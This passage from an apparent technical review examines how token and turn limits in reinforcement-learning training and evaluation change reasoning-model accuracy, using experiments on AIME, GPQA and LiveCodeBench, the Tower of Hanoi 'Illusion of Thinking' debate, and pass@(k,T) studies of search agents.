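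The two versions of Qwen also fail in different ways. At 32,000 tokens, the base model left about a third of its attempts unfinished and got about 65% right, so it rarely finished with a wrong answer. The version trained at 8,000 finished practically everything by 16,000 tokens and got more than 40% wrong. (The base model's truncation rates seem to come from a smaller sample than its accuracy, so the comparison is approximate.)

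The loss also occurs with training data other than mathematics. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained each model once on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises, and tested it on AIME. Qwen, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, was 31 points ahead at that limit but 25 points behind at 64,000. Nemotron, trained with a limit of 2,000 tokens, gained almost nothing at that limit and still ended up 11 points behind.

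### How the limit shortens reasoning

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, 77% of the base model's attempts at the DeepScaleR problems are correct. But 79% of its attempts take more than 8,000 tokens, so at most 21% can earn a reward under an 8,000-token limit. At least 56% of the attempts therefore earn zero under that limit even though they would be correct with 64,000 tokens.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one finishes with the right answer, five are cut off by the token limit but would have reached it after 8,000 tokens, and two would have got it wrong. The finished rollout gets a positive advantage and the other seven get negative ones, so training makes all seven less likely, although five contained good reasoning. Over many groups, the model learns to finish early, even on problems where doing so makes a wrong answer more likely.

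Wrong answers that finish normally can instead encourage longer answers. According to Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, if a completed answer has a negative advantage, GRPO can reduce its loss by making the end-of-answer token less likely. If the advantage is positive, the token becomes more likely. They saw the effect of negative advantages when they used PPO, the method on which GRPO builds, to train a small model on four problems that it never solved. The loss fell as its answers grew longer.

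A truncated rollout contains no end token, so training on it can't push the model towards longer answers in the same way. Most failures here are truncated, so the model learns when to stop mainly from the few short successes. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which tested it directly.

Another possible cause is that standard GRPO divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, which strengthens the update for short correct answers and weakens it for long wrong ones. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried a variant called Dr. GRPO, which divides by the token limit instead. A model trained with it scored 48.4% at 8,000 tokens and 55.6% at 64,000, about the same as with standard GRPO, so the length division isn't the main cause.

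### Forcing a model to stop or to continue

The base model may be able to give the correct answer before it finishes its reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this with budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025. When an attempt reaches the token limit, a program closes the reasoning section, adds a cue such as "Final Answer:", and gives the model extra tokens to respond. Zavidnyi and colleagues allowed 120 extra tokens on AIME, 16 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems with hidden tests).

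| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, forced to answer | Trained at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

*Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B at about 4,000 tokens. Both base-model columns include the extra tokens for the forced answer.*

On GPQA, forcing the untrained model to answer closes almost nine tenths of the gap to the trained one. Random guessing would score 25%, so most of the forced answers draw on reasoning the model had already written. Training therefore improves the GPQA score mostly by teaching the model to stop on time. On AIME, forcing closes only a quarter of the gap, because the trained model can also reach answers within 4,000 tokens that the untrained model has not reached by then.

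Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to make the model trained at 4,000 tokens reason for longer. They removed its final answer and the marker that ended its reasoning, added the word "Wait", and had it continue, repeating this up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this left accuracy on AIME unchanged and raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and did not only teach it to stop early.

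That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. The forced continuations added only about 2,600 tokens per answer on AIME, for a total of fewer than 8,000, compared with the base model's 27,000. The test shows that the trained model doesn't recover when prompted to continue, but not how well it would do if it reasoned for 27,000 tokens.

Telling the model its token budget does not solve the problem either. When the prompt gave a budget of 4,000 tokens, the base model still wrote about 23,400 on average. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained a version with the budget stated in its prompts. Stating the budget then shortened its answers from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

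### Changing the data, the scoring and the penalty

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, always with Qwen3.5-4B. All the reinforcement learning runs used a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Score at 8,000 | Score at 32,000 | Score at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
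| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Truncated rollouts left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Penalty for answers close to the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced answers for truncated rollouts | 7.0% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Weak penalty for moving away from the base model | 47.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Strong penalty for moving away from the base model | 32.4% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
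| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut solutions | 18.5% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

*AIME accuracy with 16 attempts per problem and one training run per row.*

Training on GSM8K, which is easier than DeepScaleR, lowered the model's score at 64,000 tokens by 7 points instead of 22, but also raised it much less at 8,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to less truncation, since only 24% of the base model's attempts at GSM8K problems exceed 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% on DeepScaleR. But truncation causes most failures on GSM8K too. The base model gets at most 8% of its GSM8K attempts wrong when it has 64,000 tokens, so at least three quarters of its failures at 8,000 must be unfinished attempts. The difference in difficulty may matter more, because solutions to easy problems can be shortened without losing anything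 important.

Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update removes the direct penalty on long reasoning, but the model still lost 19 points when tested at 64,000 tokens. This makes sense because training can reinforce only the correct solutions that fit within 8,000 tokens.

The overlength penalty, from *DAPO*, gradually lowers the reward from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens before the limit. It made the loss at 64,000 tokens worse (29 points) and reduced the gain at 8,000. The model trained with the penalty did better than standard GRPO only at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, which suggests that the penalty made its answers even shorter.

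In another run, the program forced an answer from each truncated rollout and rewarded it if correct. Long reasoning could then earn a reward, and both the loss at 64,000 tokens and the gain at 8,000 almost disappeared. Finishing within the limit no longer earned the model much extra reward. The test at 8,000 tokens also didn't force answers, so any improvement in the model's partial reasoning would not have counted. A fairer comparison would force answers at test time too.

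Training can include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the base model's. A weak penalty changed little. One ten times as strong kept 23 of the 41 points gained at 8,000 tokens and reduced the loss at 64,000 from 22 points to 9. This looks like the best compromise in the table, since the model also led the base model by 4 points at 32,000 tokens, but that lead is well within sampling error.

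For the last two rows, Zavidnyi and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, using only those with up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. One set contained solutions that had ended naturally. For the other, they took longer attempts, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the attempts that got it right. Training on the naturally short solutions did no harm, but training on the cut ones lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens by 38 points, more than any of the GRPO runs did. Training a model to answer when its reasoning has been cut short can therefore be enough to cause the effect, even without reinforcement learning.

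Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the lengths of the successful answers in training matter more than any single part of GRPO. The best evidence is the comparison of the two fine-tuned models, because their training differed mainly in how the solutions ended. The other evidence is weaker because the two changes that best preserved accuracy at 64,000 tokens, forced answers and naturally short solutions, also left accuracy at 8,000 tokens about the same as before training. They may have done little harm because they taught the model very little.

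### Raising the limit in stages

Developers often start training with a tight limit to save compute and raise it later, as DeepScaleR's developers did in 2025. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes another mathematics model that started with a limit of 8,000 tokens. During this stage, its average answer shrank from more than 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000, the model improved faster and more steadily than one that had skipped the first stage. They argue that it had learned to reason concisely and could use the additional tokens for harder problems. The harm from a tight limit can be temporary if training continues under a looser one.

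Training with a higher limit from the start also seems to help. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which was stated in the prompt. When tested without that statement, it scored 65.0% on AIME at 64,000 tokens, compared with 52.2% for the equivalent version trained at 4,000 and 76.1% for the base model. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots, compares training limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token limit clearly hurt complex reasoning, and the developers chose 16,000. They didn't go higher because their reward for concise answers depends on the limit and would have become ineffective.

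Researchers may miss the harm from a tight training limit if they test only on problems like those used in training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained mathematics models under different token limits and measured pass@10. On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, raising the limit beyond 256 tokens did not clearly improve pass@10. On other kinds of problem, pass@10 kept rising with the training limit, even when every model had 4,096 tokens at test time.

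### Where shorter answers cost little

On science questions and programming, training under a limit did much less damage.

| Token limit at test | GPQA, base | GPQA, trained at 8,000 | LiveCodeBench, base | LiveCodeBench, trained at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.3% | 73.1% | 17.5% | 36.2% |
| 16,000 | 69.0% | 76.1% | 27.8% | 43.1% |
| 32,000 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

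When tested at 64,000 tokens, the trained Qwen model was 2.2 points behind its base model on GPQA and 1.0 point behind on LiveCodeBench. Its answers averaged 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150 on GPQA, and 8,310 instead of 38,320 on LiveCodeBench. Someone who pays per token may accept that loss to save more than half the tokens on GPQA and almost four fifths on LiveCodeBench. The version trained at 4,000 tokens lost about 9 points on each benchmark, so the result again depends on how tight the limit is. One of the Nemotron models beat its base model by 4 points on GPQA.

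On LiveCodeBench, the base model left 45% of its attempts unfinished at 64,000 tokens, while the trained model finished all of them. The base model's lead might grow at a higher limit, unless most of its unfinished attempts are stuck. On GPQA, the base model finished every attempt, so the comparison is fair, and the gap there is small.

Other researchers shorten answers on purpose. Fatemi and colleagues recommend training first on hard problems and then on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, so that successes in the second phase encourage shorter answers. They report much shorter reasoning with equal or better accuracy. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a target for the average length instead of a hard cutoff. With targets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, it kept the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model close to the target. Training under a fixed limit shortens answers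 similarly as a side effect, and developers may not notice what the model has lost unless they also test it with more tokens.

### Training on games with no reversal

A low token limit in training does not always reduce performance at higher limits. *GlyphBench* also starts from Qwen3.5-4B and allows about 4,000 tokens per response in training, but each response is a single move in a text-based game. It trains the model on 100 games and tests it on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems, with three new attempts per problem at each of several token limits.

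| Token limit at test | Base model | Trained on games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.2% | 23.4% | +2.2 |
| 8,000 | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| 16,000 | 54.2% | 62.6% | +8.4 |
| 32,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | +7.4 |

The trained model stayed ahead at every limit, perhaps partly because very long answers help little on these problems. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the base model's accuracy by 2 points, compared with 31 points on AIME in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments.

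But the game-trained model did not lose accuracy on competition mathematics either. On seven sets of AIME and HMMT problems with a limit of 65,500 tokens, it scored 78.4% and the base model 78.6%, so a limit of 4,000 tokens during training is not enough to cause the reversal. A move in a game probably needs less reasoning than a competition problem, so fewer attempts would have reached the limit. The training methods also differed in other ways.

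It is less clear what the model learned from the games. At 32,000 tokens, training cut the truncation rate from 22.6% to 6.5%, so the share of attempts that finished rose by a factor of 1.21, while accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.13. If few truncated attempts contained a usable answer, accuracy among finished attempts fell from about 72% to 68%. Finishing more often could therefore explain the whole gain. But the additional finished attempts may be at harder problems, where the same accuracy would be an improvement. *GlyphBench* makes no claim about the cause, and notes that training on mathematics or programming also reduced truncation.

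The token limit also affected which training looked best. The model trained on mathematics led at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the comparison at 16,000 was inconclusive, and the game-trained model led by 1.2 points at 32,000. With three attempts at 32,000 tokens, the mathematics model's pass@3 was 74.7% and the game-trained model's was 74.2%, a difference within sampling error.

### What average accuracy leaves open

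Zavidnyi and colleagues report losses in average accuracy, or pass@1, which do not show how many problems the trained model can no longer solve. The average of 56.5% could mean that the model never solves 43.5% of the problems, or that it can still solve every problem but does so less reliably.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also plot pass@3 for all three models and describe the same pattern as for average accuracy, with large gains at low token limits and smaller, task-dependent gains at higher limits. Three attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model solves 5% of the time from one it never solves.

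The published error margins depend on how much accuracy varies between problems, so they roughly indicate what happens with more attempts. If pass rates follow a beta distribution, as Kazdan and colleagues assumed, the margins at 64,000 tokens imply the following values for Qwen.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79% | about 89% | about 94% |
| Trained at 8,000 tokens | 57% | about 74% | about 85% |

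On this estimate, the gap shrinks from 22 points to about 10, or six of the 60 problems. Much of the loss would then be lower reliability on problems the trained model can still solve. The trained model writes less than a quarter as many tokens per answer as the base model, so four of its attempts use fewer tokens than one by the base model. Even so, its estimated pass@4 of 74% is below the base model's 79% with one attempt. These figures depend on the assumed curve and on a single training run, and they provide little evidence about k above 16.

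AIME is also a fairly easy test for a base model that succeeds in almost four fifths of its attempts. The effect could be larger on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and long. If a problem has no correct solution shorter than 20,000 tokens, a model that always stops after about 6,000 will fail it however many attempts it makes. To measure this, researchers would have to sample both models many times at a high token limit, preferably on problems that the base model rarely solves. Zavidnyi and colleagues already have runs with 128 attempts per AIME problem for some of the base models, so part of the comparison would only require sampling the trained models the same number of times.

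## Puzzles whose written answers exceed the limit

Unlike most problems, the Tower of Hanoi has a shortest solution of known length, and with enough disks the list of moves alone is longer than the token limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others, and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Some of the largest puzzles had no answer short enough to fit within the limit, and some of the river-crossing puzzles apparently had no answer at all. But accuracy had already fallen to zero on smaller puzzles, where a full answer would have taken up less than a twentieth of the limit.

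### Four puzzles and a fall to zero

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The player must therefore move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so solving the puzzle takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

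In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers change places along a row, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 attempts per puzzle size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, at a limit of 64,000 tokens. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. A simulator carried out every move in the answer. An attempt failed if it contained an illegal move, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

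The reasoning models did better than the others on puzzles of medium size, but all of them scored zero once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. (18.2% is not a possible result from 25 attempts, so the number of attempts must have been different.) The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although it was still far below the token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

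### What fits in 64,000 tokens

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later described the comment as a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. But its main calculation is easy to check. At about 10 tokens per move, the final answer alone has the following length.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Multiple of the 64,000 limit |
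|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.1 |

The largest puzzle whose move list fits within the limit is therefore the one with 12 disks. The result for 13 disks depends on the estimated tokens per move, because that list would fit if each move took fewer than 7.8 tokens. The list for 15 disks would fit only if each move took fewer than two tokens, but each move contains three numbers.

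The models also need tokens to reason, and the answer to the 12-disk puzzle leaves them about 23,000. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves whenever a model explored a solution. A model that wrote the list in both its reasoning and its answer would need almost 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, so the largest puzzle it could finish would have 11.

If the shortest acceptable answer is longer than the limit, pass@k is zero for every k, whereas truncation that removes only some of the rollouts leaves a chance of success. More sampling cannot show whether the model failed because it lacked ability or because it lacked space for the answer. With 12 disks, 25 failures out of 25 attempts are compatible with a pass rate of up to 11%, and the same result with 15 disks gives the same upper bound. Ten thousand straight failures would lower the bound to 0.03% in either case.

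Even the truncation rate can fail to reveal the problem, because a model that gives up on a long list and submits a short wrong one has finished normally. A 15-disk puzzle could therefore pass Lu and colleagues' test for "verified hard" problems, since it has a known solution and every failed rollout might end before the limit. The reliable check is to calculate the length of the shortest answer before sampling. Raising the limit helps only slowly, because each doubling makes room for about one more disk, and a limit of a million tokens would allow 16 disks.

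### The argument that Lawsen withdrew

An earlier version of the comment put the ceiling much lower because it assumed that a model would write out the complete list of moves again after every move. For M moves, this takes about 10 × M(M + 1)/2 tokens, which is 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. The token limit would then have explained the collapse, because models would have reached it at almost exactly the number of disks where the collapse occurred.

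Readers pointed out that with large puzzles the models go straight to the final list and write it once, instead of writing this way. Lawsen corrected the argument and an error in the stated number of tokens per move, and moved the original to an appendix. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the limit of 12 or 13 disks.

A direct test supports the correction. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models puzzles with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still fell to nearly zero. However, they ran each test only once, and a single failure is compatible with a pass rate as high as 95%.

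### Failures on answers that would have fitted

Lawsen still attributes the failures to length, arguing that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. In a replication that Lawsen cites, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the output. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the list would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list without working it out. Expecting too long an answer would explain why models reason less on the largest puzzles, but not why they already fail at eight disks.

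Small errors are another possible cause. If a model gets each move right with probability a, independently of the others, it completes M moves with probability a^M. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate at eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. Keeping that accuracy fixed gives the following predictions.

| Disks | Moves | Pass rate | Pass@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% | almost 100% |
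| 8 | 255 | 18% | 99% |
| 9 | 511 | 3.3% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about one in a trillion | practically zero |

Adding one disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares the pass rate, so a model can go from regular success to no successes in 25 attempts when two disks are added, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. With 12 disks, the answer fits within the token limit, but no practical number of attempts would produce it. Lowering the error rate would help, but raising the token limit would not. With 15 disks, even a model that never made a mistake would fail because the answer exceeds the limit. Lawsen mentions a similar calculation but objects that it ignores a model's ability to adapt to its own limitations.

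In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer their critics by pointing out that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. These attempts had not run out of tokens when they went wrong. They also find it inconsistent that models sometimes fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would also produce this pattern. If a model gets each move right 99.3% of the time, 28% of attempts fail within the first 50 moves and 51% get through the first 100, whatever the size of the puzzle.

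The revised paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), so random sampling does not cause the collapse. Sampling helps here, since at a pass rate of 18.2%, eight sampled attempts include at least one success 80% of the time.

### Asking for less text

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro give its answer in pieces, which should improve results if length is the main obstacle. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached, with ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, although no single request called for a long answer. The prospect of writing a long list therefore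 cannot fully explain these results. Errors can still accumulate across stages, however, because one wrong move in any stage spoils the attempt.

Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without extended reasoning, make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than they did when writing the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves.

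Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. The token limit had therefore ruled out one form of answer to the 15-disk puzzle, but the models could give another.

But a model that can write the program may not be able to carry out its steps. The algorithm is in many textbooks, and when Shojaee and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, the models still made mistakes following it. Chan agrees that the models know the algorithm and struggle to execute hundreds of steps by hand. A fair test of execution needs a short answer that a model can reach only by following the steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies the algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled disk labels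 and asks for only the first 30 moves, which take a few hundred tokens. *LEAD* (2026) starts its prompts from a position partway through the puzzle.

All the scores come from models from 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's critique. An olympiad proof is far shorter than a list of 4,095 moves, so the medals are little evidence of how well models execute long, exact procedures, but they make it hard to treat the collapse as a general limit on reasoning.

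### River crossings without a solution

Lawsen also objects that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state the general rule that a boat for two can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four any number.

A short argument confirms that six pairs cannot cross with a boat for three. While there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds complete pairs. At most three agents can make the first crossing, which puts at most three pairs on the far bank. To bring the boat back, either all the agents return, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair does, which leaves at most two pairs across. At least four agents are then on the near bank, too many for one trip. The boat can only take another pair over, which brings the far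 bank back to three. The group can repeat this forever without finishing.

Failure on an impossible puzzle gives no information about a model, since pass@k is zero for every k and token limit. Lawsen adds that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so.

It is not entirely clear which puzzles Shojaee and colleagues ran. Their main text gives a boat capacity of three for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but the appendix can be read as limiting this to puzzles with up to five pairs. Chan, who had made the same criticism as Lawsen, later acknowledged that Shojaee and colleagues might have used a larger boat for six or more pairs. The revised paper leaves out these sizes, as well as Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

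The unsolvable sizes explain only part of the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, and its first error came as early as move 4. Chan found that models do much better on this puzzle under its traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", perhaps because they have memorised the solution.

The number of moves a puzzle takes is a poor guide to how hard it is. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The argument above may explain the difference. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one returns. With five pairs and a boat for three, the group has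 to reach one particular arrangement, with exactly two pairs across and the boat on the near bank, before the last three agents can leave together.

Unsolvable problems distort results most when researchers select problems that the model fails, because the model always fails these. Suppose a pool of 1,000 problems contains 20 that have no solution or have a wrong reference answer that no rollout matches. If the model fails all its attempts on 5% of the other 980, the hard set contains 49 sound problems and 20 faulty ones. Faulty problems make up 2% of the pool but 29% of the hard set, and no amount of training on them would produce a legitimate success.

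## Agents limited in attempts and in turns

In each turn, an agent takes an action, such as a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Evaluators usually limit the number of turns as well as attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, proposed measuring success for every combination of turn limit and attempt limit. They found that a trained agent solved more questions than its base model even when both had 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had reported the opposite for models that answer in a single turn. But the trained agent's lead was only four questions in a hundred, and a later study found that such gains depend heavily on the turn limit.

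### Attempts and turns in one table

PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T turns. Zhai and colleagues sample attempts under that turn limit and apply the same counting estimator used for ordinary pass@k.

The second dimension is meant to separate reliability from reach. Suppose a question takes two searches, one to find out who directed a film and another to look up the director's nationality. With T = 1, the pass rate may be zero, in which case more attempts would not help. With T = 2, it may be 5%, which gives a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Training that raises this 5% to 50% makes the agent more reliable. Training extends the agent's reach only if the agent starts to solve questions that it could not solve before at the same turn limit with any number of attempts. No experiment can fully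 establish that a question was out of reach, since even 64 failures in 64 attempts are compatible with a pass rate of up to 4.6%.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles. The agent could search ten paragraphs per question, two of which were relevant, and could make up to five searches. The test had three categories of 100 problems each:

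- mathematics problems without a search tool, as a control;
- comparison questions, which need two separate searches;
- bridge questions, in which the second search depends on the result of the first.

The table shows the results for bridge questions, with 64 new attempts per question at each limit.

| Searches allowed | Base, k = 1 | Trained, k = 1 | Base, k = 64 | Trained, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
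| 0 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 27.2% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 32.7% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 33.0% | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 77% | 81% |

A second search adds 9 points at k = 64 for both agents, and further searches add almost nothing. Training therefore did not teach the agent to benefit from longer chains of searches, and Zhai and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

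The base agent solved two thirds of the bridge questions at least once with a single search, although these questions are supposed to need two. With only ten paragraphs to search, it may sometimes find the second paragraph directly, or it may recall or guess the missing step. The trained agent's lead is also as large with one search as with five, so the lead cannot come only from using the first result better in a second search. Zhai and colleagues do have some evidence that this contributes, because on the five bridge questions that only the trained agent solved, the base agent had found the right first paragraph but failed to follow it up.

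On comparison questions, which agent does better on a single attempt depends on the turn limit. With two searches, the base agent is slightly ahead, at 31.6% to 29.9%. With five, the trained agent leads by 27.8% to 18.6%, because the base agent does much worse when it may search more. Zhai and colleagues argue that PASS@(k,T) cannot fall as T rises, but their proof assumes that an attempt which succeeds within two turns would proceed identically under a limit of five. The base agent's 13-point drop over 6,400 attempts is far too large to be noise, so the limit must do more than cut attempts off. The prompt doesn't mention the limit, so the agent cannot be planning around it. A low limit may help because the agent has to answer when its searches run out, which stops it from searching too long.

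### Five questions gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues base their main claim on the number of problems each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches when the search tool was available.

| Category | Base agent | Trained agent | Solved only by trained | Solved only by base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
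| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper calls the gain on bridge questions substantial and the gain on comparison questions small, although the counts are identical in the two categories. The categories differ mainly in the results of a third agent, which learned by imitating one written example for each of the same 200 training questions. It solved 85 comparison questions but only 73 bridge questions.

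If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling the two search categories gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, which is some evidence of a real gain. But the imitating agent gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training had nothing to do with mathematics, so changes of this size can appear where no effect is expected.

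The gain also appeared late. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the trained agent was only one question ahead of the base agent in each search category. It gained three more in each over the last 150 steps, while its average reward in training showed no upward trend.

To estimate the uncertainty, Zhai and colleagues simulated 64 new attempts per question, using each question's observed success rate. The trained agent's score on bridge questions averaged 77.2 in the simulations, with a 95% interval of 74 to 80 that excludes the measured 81. The simulated scores are lower because a question with one success in 64 attempts ends up with none in 37% of simulations, while a question with no successes never gains one. Simulated gains and losses averaged 5.0 and 2.7 questions, which is much closer to even than five to one.

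The evidence against imitation is stronger. Nine bridge questions were solvable only for the agent trained with GRPO, and one only for the imitating agent. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. The imitating agent also tried fewer approaches, averaging 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base agent and 46 for the GRPO agent.

Zhai and colleagues note that they did not vary the temperature from 0.7, repeat the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or a Llama model, or test the agents with more than the five searches allowed in training. Varying the temperature could change the conclusion. On bridge questions, training lowered pass@1 by about 3 points, raised pass@64 by 4 and made the searches more varied. A higher temperature can have the same effects, so the base agent might match the trained agent at large k if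 it were sampled at a slightly higher temperature.

### Gains that need enough turns

In November, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to longer tasks in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four of them: crossing a grid map (FrozenLake), writing programs and revising them after tests (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). When allowed the full number of turns, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k rose to 128. This also held for two other training methods and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

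They then fixed k at 8 and reduced the number of turns.

| Task | Maximum turns | Lead at 25% of maximum | Lead at 50% | Lead at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | −1.6 / −2.1 | +6.0 / +9.3 | +10.8 / +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | −4.8 / −11.3 | +4.5 / +2.9 | +10.7 / +9.7 |
| BFCL | 24 | −0.5 / −1.0 | +2.0 / +4.3 | +3.8 / +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 0.0 / −2.8 | +3.4 / +5.6 | +12.5 / +8.6 |

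*Lead of the GRPO-trained agent over its base model in pass@8, in percentage points, for the 4B / 8B model.*

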